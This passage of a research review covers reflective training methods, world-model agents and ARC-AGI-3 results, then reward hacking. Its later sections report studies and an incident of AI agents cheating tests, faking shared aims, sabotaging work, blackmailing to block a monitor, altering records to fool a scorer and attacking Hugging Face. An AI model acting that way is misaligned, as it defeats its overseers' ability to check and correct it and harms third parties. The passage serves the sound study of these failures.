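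Whether these methods count as RL matters less. SDPO has "reinforcement learning" in its title and ROFT has "without RL", but in both an agent acts, gets feedback and changes its weights, so both are RL under Silver and Sutton's broad definition. If RL requires a reward that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, ROFT is not RL, and SDPO is borderline because it uses the reward only to find successful attempts.

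Stuhlmüller set a different test. In Elicit's essay, he asked for training that would "deliberately reflect on what kinds of belief updates are licensed by the data". The methods come close to this in different ways:

| Method | How the system works out the lesson | What then changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Searches through continuations | Imitating the search's choice of move |
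| SDPO | Recomputes probabilities with feedback in view | Moving each token towards its new probability |
| Song and colleagues' first remedy | Tries again after criticism | Imitating second answers, weighted by reward |
| ROFT | Writes an explanation | Predicting the explanation |
| E-SPL | Writes lessons into a prompt | An ordinary policy gradient update |

SDPO is less deliberate than its description suggests, because the model only computes new probabilities for an old answer and doesn't reason about its mistake before the update. This is fast thinking with better information. Light and colleagues describe two later methods that add the reasoning, Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation and HERO, both from 2026. In these, the teacher's prompt includes a written diagnosis of the attempt.

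ROFT comes closest, because the model considers the evidence in words and may conclude that it is insufficient. But gradient descent still makes the final change by a fixed rule, as in every other method in the table. This alone shouldn't disqualify these methods, because a person who works out why a product failed doesn't choose which brain connections to strengthen either. A more useful test is whether the change in the weights matches the conclusion the system reached.

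Training on reflections sometimes produces the intended change. When Light and colleagues changed ROFT's instructions to ask how a successful attempt could have been more direct, later attempts used 12% fewer tokens, though nothing in the training penalised length. But gradient descent also changes behaviour unrelated to the lesson. After SDPO training on programming problems, Qwen3-8B's score on a creative writing test fell from 13.7 to 11.1. GRPO lowered it slightly more, to 10.8. Neither method includes a step that would have detected the decline.

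Neither method checks whether a lesson is true before training on it. AlphaZero's next search can correct a bad habit, and a wrong criticism in Song and colleagues' first method does limited harm because a failed second answer earns no reward. But ROFT trains on every explanation the model finishes, regardless of quality. If the model attributes a failure to the wrong function, ROFT trains it to repeat that mistake. Light and colleagues say the next problem is learning which explanations should be trained into the weights.

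## Learning quickly in an unfamiliar environment

Even the reflective methods that change a model's weights usually need hundreds or thousands of attempts, while people often need only a few. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) report that people can usually play an unfamiliar video game competently within minutes, while deep RL systems, which use RL to train a neural network, needed tens or hundreds of hours of play to do as well at Atari games. The trained systems also failed when the game board changed even slightly.

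*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) attributes much of people's flexibility to planning. It conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, with little or no extra practice. A player who knows how the game works can plan for the new goal immediately, but a network that has learned only which button tends to raise the score needs more training.

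### An agent that forms theories of a game

Tsividis and colleagues built an agent called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) that starts with some of the knowledge people bring to a game. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and their collisions, so it doesn't have to interpret pixels. It also has a simple language for describing games, the same one that defines the test games. A theory in this language specifies how each kind of object moves by itself, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game in a win or a loss.

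EMPA compares theories by how well they predict what it has seen:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a theory, $s$ the sequence of game states and $a$ the agent's actions. All theories start equally likely. Suppose the agent walks into a blue block and the block vanishes. This outcome is very unlikely under theories in which the player pushes blue blocks, so one collision is enough to reject them.

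With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ games, so identifying one takes about 125 bits of information. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so an agent that learned only from results would need at least 125 games to identify all the rules. EMPA distinguishes 14 types of interaction, and seeing which one occurs can supply nearly four bits in a single move. A player doesn't need to know every rule to win, but the calculation shows why an agent that learns from everything it sees can need so little play.

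EMPA also explores in order to learn. It looks for pairs of object types that it has never seen touch and plans a route to bring them together, even if this takes many moves. It plans by using its most probable theory to simulate the results of different moves. It rates moves higher if they win the game, reach a subgoal such as picking up a key, or get closer to either.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games and compared it with 300 people, 20 for each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. The players knew only which keys they could press and that they should try to work out the rules. If a player finished $n$ of a game's $N$ levels in $T$ steps, the researchers scored its learning efficiency as

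$$\kappa = \frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{n}{T}$$

EMPA did better than people on about two thirds of the games, and was within a factor of ten of their efficiency on 79 of the 90. A deep RL system called DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and did not solve the others within a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, compared with a handful of times for people and EMPA.

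Replacing EMPA's planned exploration with random moves made it fail at many games, so good exploration accounts for part of its success. But the comparison with DDQN is little evidence about whether RL could reach the same efficiency by other means. DDQN started with no knowledge of objects, and it was still trying moves at random by the time people usually finished a game (under 1,000 steps). Tsividis and colleagues say they didn't intend it as a serious rival. EMPA's advantage came from knowledge its designers had built in, and the language of its theories fitted the games closely. For example, it assumes that the same collision always has the same effect. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work if the agent's possible theories matched the world less closely.

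### Planning with a world model

EMPA's theory is a world model, and agents with very different kinds of world model use them in much the same way:

1. The agent proposes several sequences of actions.
2. It uses the world model to predict where each sequence would lead.
3. It scores the predicted results and picks the best sequence.
4. It takes the first action, or the first few.
5. It compares what happened with the prediction. If they differ, it corrects the model, and then it plans again.

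Engineers call this model-predictive control when the agent replans at every step. Replanning matters because small errors add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a 50-step plan will go entirely as predicted only about 60% of the time.

Planning also brings a risk like the one Karpathy described with model judges. An agent that searches through thousands of imagined futures may pick one that looks good only because of an error in the world model. Unlike with a model judge, the agent then tries the plan, sees it fail and can correct the world model.

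Planning takes computation that could otherwise go into training. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) finds that agents do best when they combine a trained network with a moderate amount of planning for each move. AlphaZero combines the two in a similar way.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, wants planning with a world model to replace most RL. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks people can do this because they already know a lot about how the physical world behaves, mostly from watching it. He therefore argues that an agent should learn its world model mainly by predicting what it observes, which needs no reward. When it acts, it should search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The designers fix part of this cost, and the agent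 learns to estimate the rest. LeCun has advised researchers to abandon RL in favour of model-predictive control, and to use RL only to adjust the world model or the cost estimate when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

The driver in LeCun's example learns from very little practice, but only after sixteen years or more of other experience. LeCun proposes giving machines an equivalent of those years through prediction. His world model would be a neural network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. EMPA's theory, by contrast, is a short list of rules.

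### World models written as programs

EMPA can consider only theories that fit the language its designers chose. A language model can write a world model in an ordinary programming language, which can express many more theories. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) tried this in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. Their agent acts in an environment and records what each action did. A language model then writes a Python program that should reproduce the record. If the program gets a step wrong, the language model uses the error to revise the code. A planner uses the finished program to choose the next actions.

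Among programs that fit the record, WorldCoder also prefers those that predict the agent can reach its goal. The agent explores by acting on these optimistic guesses, and a plan that fails provides new evidence. On simple grid puzzles it needed far fewer actions than deep RL, though the language model's pretraining data probably described some of these puzzles.

Newer agents use programs of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. DreamTeam, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, uses six agents with different roles to build and revise a shared executable world model as they play. Its developers reported 38.1% on the public games in May 2026, at a cost of $18,000. *Schema* (2026) applies program induction, which infers a program from examples of what it does, to all 25 public games.

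GPT-6 Astra has built such models without designers assigning it roles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which it could write and run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat, and later for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. It followed the same loop of predicting, observing and correcting, but chose the form of its theory as it went along.

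More machinery doesn't always help these systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a prize-winning competition entry whose best run had all its extra machinery turned off. The entry's author also found that checks on the public games poorly predicted its leaderboard rank.

### Slow training that produces fast learning

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) explain quick learning differently in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*. They agree that early deep RL was slow, and give two reasons. Each update has to be small, or it will overwrite what the network has already learned. The network also starts with only weak assumptions about its task, so training has to narrow down a huge range of possibilities.

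They argue that both problems have solutions within RL. An agent can store individual experiences in memory and look up similar ones when it has to act, so it can use an experience at once instead of waiting for many small weight changes. It can also acquire better assumptions by training on many related tasks, which researchers call meta-learning.

Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, each of which pays out with some unknown probability. It gets 100 pulls, and its input includes its earlier choices and payouts. Then the probabilities change and a new round begins. RL adjusts the weights over thousands of rounds to increase

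$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t\right]$$

which is the average total payout over a round, where $r_t$ is the payout from pull $t$. The network can't memorise the better lever, because it changes from round to round. To do well, it has to try both levers early on and then favour the one that pays more. After training, it can do this with its weights fixed, since the results of earlier pulls change its internal activity and so its next choice. Slow learning in the weights has produced a faster kind of learning that takes place within the task.

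On this account, RL and deliberation can be compatible. A language model that forms a hypothesis about a game, tests it and revises it may have learned these habits through RL on other problems. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL taught a model useful things about what to write at particular points in a response. The model could have learned the habits in pretraining too, since people often write about testing an idea and giving it up. Tsividis and colleagues also name meta-learning as a way other agents might acquire what the researchers built into EMPA.

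Comparisons of sample efficiency therefore depend on where the counting starts. DDQN starts with a blank network, while a person starts with a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution supplied. EMPA's count leaves out its designers' work. A language model may learn a game in 50 moves, but only after training on trillions of tokens. Its quick learning is just as useful despite this, because the slow training happens once and the model can use it on every new task.

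Fast learning of this kind works best on tasks like those in training. A network trained only on two independent levers may do badly if pulling one changes the odds on the other. So testing whether a model can learn in general requires tasks that its developers haven't prepared it for.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its benchmark to test how quickly a player learns in an unfamiliar environment. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark contains 135 games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning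 or what the controls do.

The games rely on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents that pursue goals, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers tested the games with programs that played at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs never beat a level after the first, so plain RL would have almost nothing to learn from on those levels.

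Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. In this sense, people can solve 100% of the environments, as the foundation states, but an individual player might not finish them all.

Each level's score depends on the number of actions. If a person needs $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the level is worth

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. The value of $h$ comes from roughly the middle of the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a model at five times the human median to save money.

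Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model only on its actions in the game, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation doesn't affect the score. A model can simulate a thousand plans before it makes one move. The score therefore measures how much experience a model needs, but it is a poor measure of how much computation the model uses. Reporting costs beside the scores gives some indication of that.

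### From half a percent to nearly full marks

RL did fairly well in a preview of the benchmark in July 2025. The top AI entry, StochasticGoose, used RL with a small image-processing network and scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The full benchmark has many more games, so this score isn't comparable with later scores.

When the full version came out in March 2026, leading language models did very badly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave 0.37% as the best result, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation revised its scoring and figures in April, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article, gives the scores of two models that came before the largest jumps:

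| Model | Official score, standard conditions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that connects it to the game and determines what it can remember. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI objected that this harness put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage by discarding its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised old context when it grew too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with these settings, compared with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold rise,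 but OpenAI claimed a threefold one, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as long as they were available to everyone and had not been developed for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions, and the difference for Astra is very large. The second harness in this table uses OpenAI's own tools for keeping reasoning and managing context:

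| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helps with the standard harness but makes hardly any difference with OpenAI's tools, so what the model could carry from one turn to the next mattered more than how long it thought at each turn. The 99.9% and 62.7% results come from the same model on the same set of private games, so further training doesn't explain the increase.

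Under the second condition, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they solved. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt and another $5 for each game they finished.

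### What the scores show about learning

To do this well, Astra had to work out a game's rules while it played. The games were private, it had no instructions, and random play would almost never have beaten the later levels. Its weights stayed fixed during play, so what it learned about each game had to be in its context. Some of this appears in the notes it kept with the standard harness, where it recorded object positions, what each control did and the next steps of its plan in a shorthand it made up for the game. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-3 as a test of this ability to revise a view during a task, though not as a definition of reasoning.

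This counts against the view that language models can't build world models and plan with them, though it supports LeCun's belief that planning with a world model is a good way to act. He could fairly reply that the games, unlike the physical world, are small, predictable and made of discrete cells. ARC Prize expresses a similar reservation and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as people can.

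A model may need few actions because it learns quickly from what it sees, or because it recognises a familiar kind of puzzle and has little to learn. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Across the whole set, it outperformed Opus 4.8, but by a much smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-3.

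Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result might be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broad, though small. The models were tested on too few unfamiliar games to show how far the improvement extends.

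Even if the learning is general, we can't tell from the scores which part of training produced it. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. RL alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also reasoning models and both scored 0.5% or less. The difference could have come from better pretraining, RL on new kinds of task, training in keeping good notes, or some mixture of these.

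Perception may also have been a bottleneck. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 mainly to perception rather than planning. The foundation had rejected this explanation because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-built strategy and kept the grid format the same. But it still scored 0% on another game with the same strategy, so the result shows only that the model could read one game well enough.

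Laboratories may also have trained their models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation suspects that they did something similar for its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never mentioned it. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, but nobody has shown that either was trained on imitations of it.

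The foundation would count such training as overfitting to the benchmark. The training would also resemble what Botvinick and colleagues describe, in which slow practice on many games produces a model that learns the next one quickly. How useful that is depends on how much the next game can differ from the practice games. Ning compares ARC-AGI-3 with early coding benchmarks. Models mastered those benchmarks before becoming useful for a wider range of programming work, and he expects interactive reasoning to develop in the same way.

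## How each way of learning shapes an agent's goals

Training a model on tasks that imitate a benchmark can raise its score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Reward hacking has the same result, but the model finds a flaw in the scoring on its own during training. The training update then reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning that led the model to exploit the flaw. A model that learns to cheat on tests may therefore learn to prioritize passing them over doing what its developers asked.

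### How a flawed reward teaches cheating

A reward is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a system that behaves according to $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ gives

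$$\hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

Suppose a programming model gets a reward of 1 for each problem where its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. At first it solves 60% of the problems and fails the tests on the rest. After more training it solves 30%, and passes the tests on the other 70% by printing the expected outputs without computing them. Its average reward has risen from 0.6 to 1, even though it solves half as many problems.

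Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to rule this out. If a system can behave in any way, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every possible behaviour as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. Leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't help. But the theorem shows only that harmful behaviour is possible, and training may never find it. An inaccurate proxy can also be harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a scorer that gives every answer the same number of extra points still ranks the answers correctly.

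When a task is impossible to solve honestly, GRPO can only reinforce cheating. Suppose a mistake in the test makes a task impossible, and the model cheats in one of eight attempts. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.88, and each of the seven honest attempts gets −0.13. Every token of the cheating attempt becomes more likely, including any sentence that states a plan to cheat. If the model doesn't cheat in any attempt, all eight fail and it learns nothing.

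*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on an imperfect reward can create new failures in a model, as well as limit how much it learns. It tested GRPO and two similar algorithms. Where the reward treated different kinds of mistake unequally, models learned to refuse harmless requests. Others learned to give a template answer that earned reward whatever the input was. The problem shrank as the rewards improved.

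### Search by selection

In Elicit's essay, Stuhlmüller wants to get from imitation to planning with little blind search because he thinks that reaching powerful planning by strong selection could be catastrophic. As long as a system succeeds on its training problems, no one can tell from the reward whether it was trying to do the task or get the score.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can exploit a scorer's flaws even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers use a trick that makes the scorer rate them above every honest answer. A program that generates 100 answers and returns the highest-scoring one will return a trick answer 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so 63% of the time.

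Developers often restrain training by limiting how far a model's behaviour moves from where it started, as DeepSeek did with R1. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For the best of $n$ answers, Wahi cites a proof that it is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. This grows slowly, but Wahi argues that distance alone is a poor guide to danger. A long move can be harmless if the scorer stays accurate along the way, and a short one can lead straight to an exploit that was already nearby.

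AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and a score determines which versions survive, also cheats often. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports interviews with AlphaEvolve users about mathematical work. One user said the system had made a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The developers had listed the reward hacks they knew about in the instructions of a critique agent, which checked each experiment before it began. The critic caught common problems, but new hacks still emerged during the search.

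Stuhlmüller objects to blind search, but AlphaEvolve's search isn't blind, because a capable model proposes each change. According to the same paper, this is why its exploits are so ingenious. Better reasoning about what to try next doesn't remove the danger if the search still uses a flawed score to select the winner.

### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests is worrying mainly because of emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Without this effect, the cheating might only be a nuisance to programmers. Jan Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, after training models to imitate insecure code.

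Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same thing with RL later that year. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid's team gave the model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and then also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work, though nobody had rewarded it for any of this. Three remedies helped: stopping the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

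*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced the main result. It used 103 programming problems whose tests had been made incorrect so that honest solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to cheat. After 24 GRPO steps, the copies of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

The researchers then scored each copy on ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model, acting as an auditor, tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In the tenth, the model was a trading assistant that would get more influence if it framed a human colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but not in runs that never learned to cheat.

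Inoculation prompting worked here too. When the training instructions said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training doesn't strengthen a tendency to defy them.

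Jose and Stastny also tried to put the same permission into the model's beliefs. Before RL, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then defended this view when questioned directly, under hostile instructions and in debate. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without this training, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

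They suspect that the documents strengthened a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat did adopt those positions. This matters for methods such as ROFT, which train a model on written lessons, because a model can repeat a lesson and argue for it while later training still changes the model in ways one wouldn't expect from the lesson.

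Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of programming tasks that could be cheated in different ways, and let the models find the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. Both models then cheated on tasks unlike those in training, including a chess test. But they showed almost no misalignment on five of the six tests from the Anthropic study. The exception was a test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed, as it had before training.

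| Experiment | How the model learned about cheats | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents before RL | Strong and consistent |
| UK AI Security Institute's reproduction | Documents before RL | Some, but inconsistent: about 4–12% at best |
| Jose and Stastny | Hints in the instructions | A clear rise |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | By trial and error | Almost none |

The table suggests that telling a model about reward hacking helps turn the hacking into a character trait. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible, since documents about cheating may teach the model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of behaviour, with a bad reputation. Another of their explanations is that a model that can always use the same trick may come to cheat in general, while one that needs a different trick for each task may learn only those tricks. Jose and Stastny's model had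 just two tricks to learn, which fits either explanation. The four experiments also differed in models, tasks and length of training, and Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their own training may have been too weak.

Both of their models did develop emergent misalignment when the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate demonstrations of harmless cheating. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some became misaligned more broadly. So bad behavior can spread beyond the training examples without RL. RL adds a search that finds cheats nobody demonstrated, and Stuhlmüller's complaint applies best to this search.

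The remedies are also less certain to work than the headline results suggest. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. If so, a model could pass the usual tests and still be misaligned.

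### Scarce lessons about values

Yudelson and Ivanov ran a small test that bears on Stuhlmüller's worry that an inefficient learner will gain too little from scarce human feedback about values. Partway through training, they added an instruction never to cheat. One version described cheating as among the clearest signs of a broken, misaligned model. The models briefly cheated less and their reward fell. But training still rewarded cheating, and this outweighed the few sentences about what people wanted. Cheating and reward rose again, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the instruction.

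With inoculation prompting, by contrast, a sentence or two in the instructions changed how an entire training run affected the model. The difference is that the inoculating instruction agreed with the reward, while the prohibition contradicted it. A language model can therefore learn a good deal from very little human guidance, but that guidance may lose its effect if training keeps rewarding the model for ignoring it. These experiments used instructions, so they don't show how well a model would learn from a small number of human ratings mixed into a large RL run.

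### Agents that studied their own scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must show it can exploit a known weakness in a program. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to one another on an unauthorised message board.

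METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which they hoped to find out from other ExploitGym runs stored there. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead says that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR found this a weaker motive, because many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

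Many were probably right. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents could produce the required answers within hours, but they thought the scorer would check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never built that check, yet much of what the agents did next was an effort to pass it.

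At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed clear interest in altering those records. Whenever these agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might help other agents. An agent that wanted only a high score for its own attempt would have no reason to take that risk. RL had apparently produced a messier mix of tendencies than the pursuit of reward alone, including persistence, a strong interest in scoring and a readiness to help other agents.

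OpenAI traced part of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the stored original, copied it and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and that agents probed the surrounding computer system more during at least one of them. Tools and internet access sometimes failed in training, so some tasks could not be solved as intended. On such tasks, GRPO can end up rewarding only the attempts that break the rules.

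The evidence fits the mechanism, but OpenAI did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the faulty tasks. METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. So it remains uncertain how much these rewards contributed.

### Reflection under a flawed score

Unlike plain RL, a deliberate learner can read the record of an attempt, notice that the test was wrong and decide that the success proves nothing. Stuhlmüller's example of the failed product launch depended on this ability to see which conclusions not to draw. Whether a reflective system uses the ability depends on what it does with the lesson afterwards. GEPA, for instance, keeps a new prompt only if the prompt raises the score, so if reflection uncovers a loophole, a prompt written to avoid it will lose to one written to exploit it.

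Biddulph and Carroll tested GEPA on rewards that they had deliberately made exploitable. They describe three tasks in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*:

| Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | It pays for following the hint when there is one |
| Advice to users with doubtful beliefs, some trusting and some sceptical | It pays for agreeing with the trusting users |
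| Chains of words, each linked to the next by a common phrase, followed by the model's criticism of its own chain | The grader reads the criticism, so admitting faults costs points |

In the advice task, GEPA's reflecting model worked out what the reward favoured and wrote it into the prompt as professional-sounding instructions for "Expert" performance. The model giving advice should check what the system remembered about each user. If the user normally consulted doctors or lawyers, it should explain that the user's belief was false. If the user followed advice without checking, it should confirm the belief and support it with talk of hidden knowledge or advanced technology.

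Across all three tasks, most prompts that caused frequent cheating described the cheating openly. After a language model deleted only the exploitative instructions, cheating generally fell and true performance improved, since the prompts also contained useful advice. In a few cases, the leftover wording still encouraged cheating in an indirect way.

RL earned a higher reward than any GEPA prompt on two of the three tasks, so GEPA may do less damage under a flawed reward partly because it is a weaker optimiser. GEPA earned a higher reward when Biddulph and Carroll gave it examples from an RL-trained model, so a stronger reflective method would probably find more of the exploits. They also designed the rewards to be hackable, so the results can't show how often reflection goes wrong in ordinary use.

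Wahi reports an unplanned flaw in a working product. The system had to find defects and explain them, and a model judged whether the explanations were sound. One edit to the prompt made the explanations use vocabulary that the judging model was more likely to pass. This raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. In a separate incident, incorrect labels led the optimiser to remove correct rules.

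Lessons learned through reflection can also fit the scored tasks too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA improved an agent's prompt on two successive sets of computer tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, and most of the additions were named lessons about particular tasks. The prompt appeared to contain details that applied only to the first set, and the agent performed worse when the tasks changed.

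Some evidence from image generation supports the opposite view. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) trains an image model towards a corrected version of its current attempt, while ordinary RL reinforces any sample that scores well. Because the correction starts from the model's own output, the update should keep the model away from strange images that happen to score well. The paper reports better results on rewards that were not used in training. This supports using reflection to set the direction of an update, though the benefit depends on the corrections being real improvements.

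ROFT would be a better test than GEPA of whether deliberation can resist a bad reward, because ROFT trains on a model's explanations without selecting them by score. Running it on Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests would show whether the model writes that the tests were broken or learns to write explanations that praise it for passing them.

### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision uses the step-by-step rewards that DeepSeek tried for credit assignment, but its purpose is to stop rewarding tricks that an overseer doesn't understand or wouldn't approve. The overseer therefore judges each step by whether it seems sensible, whatever the final result.

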